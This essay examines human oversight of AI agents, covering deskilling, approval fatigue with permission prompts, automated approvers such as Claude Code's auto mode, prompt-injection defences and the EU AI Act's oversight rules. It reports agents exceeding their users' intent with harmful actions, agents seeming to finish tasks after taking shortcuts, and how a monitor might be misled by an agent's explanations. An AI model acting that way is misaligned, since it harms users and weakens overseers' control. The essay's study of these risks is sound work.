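Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to most human oversight. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human, including taking over when the automation fails. The human then spends most of the time watching and loses the skills needed to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, but after enough time spent only monitoring, may make it swing back and forth around the target as a beginner would.

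Operators also lose knowledge when they stop running a process, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first automated plants worked well partly because their operators had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary operation.

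Restriction can make this worse by taking away practice at choosing. An overseer who can never select "fly lower" gets no feedback on when it works, and one who has a single button gets no practice at comparing actions. In the drone experiment, participants with six actions improved more between the first and ninth rounds than those with two. They may have learned more because they had to tell the actions apart, but they also started worse and had more room to improve. Participants who had practised with one button never went on to use all six, which would have directly tested how restriction affects skill.

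Losing a skill matters only if the overseer will need it later. When a rule permanently forbids landings in schoolyards, the overseer doesn't need to be good at landing there. The danger is greatest with limits that lift when the AI model is uncertain. After months with only one or two buttons enabled, the overseer suddenly has to choose among all six, in the cases that are hardest for the model.

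Cognitive support can erode skills too. Bainbridge notes that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice at working things out and react more slowly than if they had decided for themselves. The best-known recent evidence also concerns support that informs. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

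The doctors had always been free to disagree with the tool, so an employer can't avoid the loss of skill just by choosing information over restriction. But this was an observational study, and the workload or the mix of patients, for example, might have changed at the centres during the same months. The study also had no group of doctors whose options the AI restricted, so it can't show whether information or restriction does more damage to skill.

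The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that better AI makes the problem worse, because overseers hand over more of the work that used to keep them competent. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing what is missing from them. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how any group of overseers changed over time. It recommends regular practice without the AI, like the hours pilots must fly without autopilot.

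Bainbridge similarly suggests either a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator. For a restricted overseer, the simulator should have every button enabled, so that they can make mistakes with the dangerous ones and see the results. Since a trainer can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge recommends that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely have to intervene.

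## Approval of AI agents' actions, and what the law requires

A software agent is an AI system that does tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents stop before a risky action and ask a person for permission. That person can often do little more than agree or refuse, but unlike the drone's overseer, they can usually prevent harm by refusing.

### What the approver sees

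In manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can read a project's files freely but needs the developer's permission to change them or to run most commands. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks to run a program's tests. The developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (npm test) and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can choose from four answers: yes, yes and stop asking about this command, yes and let an automated check review later actions, and no. A developer who refuses can add a reason, which the agent takes into account as it continues.

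The approval prompt shows the exact command, but the approver also has to know what the command would do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions a one-line command, readable to a programmer but not to most office workers, that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder. Anthropic could rely on prompts for Claude Code because most of Claude Code's users are developers, but it chose a different design for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

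In Baum and Laux's terms, a user who answers every prompt is a gate, but experienced users tend to become switches. Anthropic reports that they use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This behavior is closer to what Baum and Laux mean by oversight, but it depends on the user noticing that the agent has gone off course, which is harder when several agents are running at once.

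### Approval fatigue

People who have to click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that anyone was careless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

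A figure like 13.6% could mean that people read every prompt but usually fail to recognise the danger, or that they would recognise nearly every danger but read only about one prompt in seven. A clearer explanation might help in the first case, but it doesn't help someone who isn't reading. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They can hardly have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like, so lapses of attention seem to be a large part of the problem.

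The testers worked in a test environment, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check that it sells as part of its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

One remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code's sandbox confines the agent's commands to certain folders and approved internet servers, and the user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to reach something outside them. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, although the decline over long sessions suggests that they might.

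### An automated approver

The other remedy is to have a second AI model approve actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this option in March 2026, and since 14 August it has been the default for new sessions on several plans. A quick filter first flags actions that might be dangerous. The model then examines each flagged action again, more carefully, and allows or blocks it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the human takes over.

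The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to lead the model to a bad decision. Human approvers don't have this protection, because the prompt they see includes a description of the command.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 actions in which a real agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

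In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may want it to delete old copies of the code from their own computer, but not from the server that their colleagues use. The user knows which they meant, but the model has to guess. So the human knows the purpose of the task better, although the model pays attention more reliably.

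This suggests asking people about purposes and leaving most individual commands to the model. Users seem more willing to engage with questions about purposes. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but people are at least reading the plans.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to a live product, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and the figures don't show how common harm is in unflagged sessions.

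Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. A careful engineer examining one important command can give it more attention than a tester on their fiftieth prompt. The advice is sound only if the employer keeps prompts few enough for someone to read them.

### Labels, locks and administrator settings

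Companies that sell agents use both cognitive support and restriction. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced one of each. Both are meant to reduce the danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, to make the system leak private data.

The "Elevated Risk" label informs users without restricting them. It appears, for example, beside the setting that gives OpenAI's programming agent Codex access to the internet. The user can read on the screen what the setting changes, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate, and can then switch it on. A warning is better placed here than in the middle of a task, because the user decides once and has time to think.

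Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's agent mode, limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and prevents file downloads. It limits the user as well as the AI. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, users can't approve network access for code written in Canvas, a ChatGPT workspace, even if they have a good reason.

How firm a limit Lockdown Mode is depends on the account. It is a soft limit for people with personal accounts, who turn it on themselves and can turn it off for a single chat. It is a restriction for employees in managed workspaces, who have to ask an owner to restore access. In Lockdown Mode, search results may be out of date or missing, and a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong.

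Some administrator settings limit only the overseer. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes one that prevents users of the programming assistant Copilot from automatically skipping permission prompts. Anthropic offers a similar setting, and administrators can also make Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules.

These settings may make each prompt less useful. People often skip prompts when there are too many, and forcing them to answer every one could cause the fatigue that the testers showed. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers to skip permission checks entirely. An employer who makes prompts compulsory should therefore also reduce their number, for example with a sandbox.

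Claude Cowork has a stricter design. Its code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the user's files, and can reach only the folders that the user has chosen. In the first version, no part of the program could grant an exception. Anthropic argues that when approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks, administrators should set a boundary that is always on. Such a user lacks understanding rather than attention. Better information might provide that understanding in principle, but not in the time an office worker has for an approval prompt.

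| Measure | Type | Whom it limits |
|---|---|---|
| "Elevated Risk" label | Cognitive support | Nobody |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Limit on the agent | The agent, though the user can approve access outside it |
| Lockdown Mode on a personal account | Soft limit | ChatGPT, and the user until they switch it off |
| Lockdown Mode in a managed workspace | Restriction | ChatGPT and the employee |
| Administrator setting that keeps prompts on | Restriction | The user |
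| Claude Cowork's first virtual machine | Restriction | The agent, and the user, who chose the folders but couldn't approve exceptions |

### What recent research recommends for agents

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report on AI agents by Passi and Singh, was published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026 and is based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It argues that an overseer needs four things: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. The first two correspond roughly to epistemic access and the third to causal power. An overseer who can pause an agent still needs the first two to tell when to do so.

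When the laboratory's scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks, an agent sometimes seems to have completed a task but turns out to have taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A person who had approved each command might have missed this, because the fault was in the method. Passi and Singh distinguish three kinds of oversight that each catch different failures. The overseer can set the task and its limits beforehand, watch the agent while it works, or reconstruct what it did afterwards.

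They recommend that companies building agents make it easier to trace a result back to the work that produced it, and interrupt the user only at carefully chosen points. Employers should give overseers time, training and authority, and make sure somebody can examine the records after a failure. Otherwise the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Fieldwork in a laboratory is a good way to find out how oversight fails, but it can't establish how much these measures would help.

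The framework by Gaube and colleagues lists three increasingly demanding ways for a human to make an AI system safer. The human can take over when the AI reaches its limits, find and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two do better than either would alone. Permission prompts rely on the human to catch errors. In auto mode, the human's role is mostly to take over, since they step in after repeated blocks. But to take over safely, they need to know what the agent has been doing, and someone who has left it running for three hours may not know.

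If people stop approving actions one by one, more of their work will be reading records afterwards. Faas and colleagues' October 2026 study of university tutors is the best evidence on what that is like over several months. Each tutor had to review at least five of an AI assistant's conversations a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires, then made six changes to the interface for the final weeks.

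The tutors had enough freedom and a tolerable workload, but found the task repetitive and felt cut off from the students and from one another. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and they valued being able to share examples with other tutors, but they still doubted whether their feedback mattered. With eight tutors and one course, the study can't show how common these problems are. Even so, an employer who has people review an agent's logs would be wise to let them choose which logs to read and to tell them what changed because of their feedback.

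Other researchers focus on how much an agent should be able to do. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose giving an agent more power only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that someone will detect its failures and that recovery is possible. Whether these conditions hold depends on the action. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a single click can be very risky if it confirms a destructive action, and that two ways of acting may look equally powerful but differ greatly in how easily someone can inspect or undo the result.

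### One agent with four powers

Suppose a small company has an agent that helps with its accounts and can read files, send emails, make payments and delete backups. For each power, the company can let the agent use it freely, require an informed approval from one person, require a second signature, or remove the power. The choice should depend on whether somebody can undo the action, how often the action is right, and what the approver can know when the approval prompt appears.

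Reading invoices changes nothing, and the agent may do it hundreds of times a day. If it had to ask for approval each time, the approver would soon stop reading the requests, including the important ones. So the agent should be able to read without asking, but only in the folders it needs. Reading becomes dangerous if the agent sends what it has read to the wrong person, which is a good reason not to give it access to passwords and personnel files.

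Nobody can reliably take back an email, but nearly all of the agent's emails will be fine, and removing its ability to send them would make it much less useful. Almost everything the approver needs fits on the screen: the recipient, the full text and the attachments. The prompt should also highlight anything the agent chose itself, such as an address it guessed from a first name. One informed approval is enough. If there are too many emails to read, the company could require approval only for those sent outside the company.

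The approver of a payment can see the payee and the amount, but can't tell from these whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. A second person should check the details against the company's own records, or phone the supplier, before signing. As in the calculation for two overseers, the second signature adds little protection if the second person just copies the first person's decision. The company could exempt small payments to accounts it has paid before, so that both approvers have time for the unusual ones.

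The agent shouldn't be able to delete backups at all. Backups allow the company to undo the agent's other mistakes, and nobody looking at an approval prompt can know which one they will need next month. Legitimate requests to delete one, such as when a former customer has a legal right to have their data erased, are rare and can wait a few days, so someone can handle them through a separate procedure outside the agent. This also limits the overseer, who can no longer approve a deletion the agent proposes.

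| Power | Can somebody undo it? | How often is it right? | What can the approver know? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Nothing to undo, unless the contents leak | Nearly always | Little need to ask | Free use in chosen folders |
| Send email | No | Nearly always | Almost everything, from the screen | Informed approval |
| Make payments | Sometimes, with difficulty | Usually | The amount, but not whether the account is genuine | Second signature |
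| Delete backups | No | Rarely | Not which backup will matter later | Removal |

The break-even condition for restriction gives a rough check. Suppose only 5% of the deletions the agent proposes are right, and the approver accepts all of those and 86% of the wrong ones, the rate at which the testers accepted dangerous commands. Removing the power is then better unless blocking a right deletion does more than about 16 times as much harm as allowing a wrong one. Blocking a right deletion will usually do far less harm than that.

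If 99% of the emails are right and the approver is just as inattentive, removal is better only if a wrong email does more than about 115 times as much harm as holding back a right one. A wrong email with the whole customer list attached could do that much harm, but a wrong reminder about an unpaid bill could not, so the company could block that attachment and keep the approval for everything else. These shares are invented, and an approver who sees ten prompts a day should do much better than the testers.

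### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most office and programming agents won't fall under Article 14, which applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on what the system is for, so Article 14 normally covers an agent that filters job applications but not one that pays invoices.

The first of the article's five paragraphs requires the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The third requires oversight measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out.

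The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

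The first three items concern what the overseer understands, and the last two concern what the overseer can do. The second is the weakest, because a person can be aware of over-reliance and still approve the fiftieth prompt without reading it. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

An automated approver alone wouldn't satisfy these rules, because the Act requires oversight by natural persons. A company could still use an automated approver to screen a high-risk agent's actions, as long as a human can also monitor the agent and stop it.

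The fifth paragraph restricts deployers of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so either of them can prevent action by refusing. For law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement doesn't apply where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large gap, because police and border forces are among the most likely users.

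The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

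The article leaves the technical details to European standards, which the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised, the law presumes that the provider meets the requirements covered by that standard. The two bodies missed their original deadline, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. Without such a standard, a provider must work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means.

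### Whether a one-option menu could comply

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how many options an overseer must have, so whether a screen with only one proposal complies depends on what happens when the overseer refuses it. If an agent proposes rejecting a job applicant, and the recruiter can decline, reopen the application and make their own decision, then the recruiter can disregard the output without serious harm in the meantime, and the screen could comply.

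A screen with only an "approve" button, and no other way to refuse or stop, almost certainly couldn't meet the legal requirement for human oversight, because the overseer would be unable to override the output or stop the system.

The one-button drone, if it counts as high-risk, falls between these cases. The overseer can refuse the proposed manoeuvre, but the drone then crashes, which is not a safe state. Its maker might argue that more control would not be appropriate or proportionate when the overseer has only seven seconds. A better answer would be to make the drone hover or land in a safe place whenever the overseer refuses, which would make the single button much easier to defend.

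It also matters whether the AI model or the employer restricts the overseer's options. When a model greys out five buttons, its classification of them as unsafe is arguably an output too, and the overseer can't override it. A fixed rule that the employer wrote, such as a ban on landing in schoolyards, doesn't raise this problem. The Act even encourages some fixed limits, since its recitals mention built-in constraints that the AI system can't override, but those constraints limit the AI and leave the human free to intervene.

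### Data protection law

European data protection law is already relevant to approvals that are only a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but these generally come with a right to human intervention.

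The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities that is now the European Data Protection Board, said in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". The human's involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If they routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

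Giving a reviewer only the option to approve is therefore harder to defend under this test than under the AI Act, because the reviewer has no authority to change anything. Reviewers who never look at the evidence may also fail the test, even if they have every option available.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated credit scores, which banks used to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. So an employer whose recruiter approves 97% of an agent's rejections can't rely on the recruiter's approval alone, and would need evidence that the recruiter read the applications and could have changed the result.
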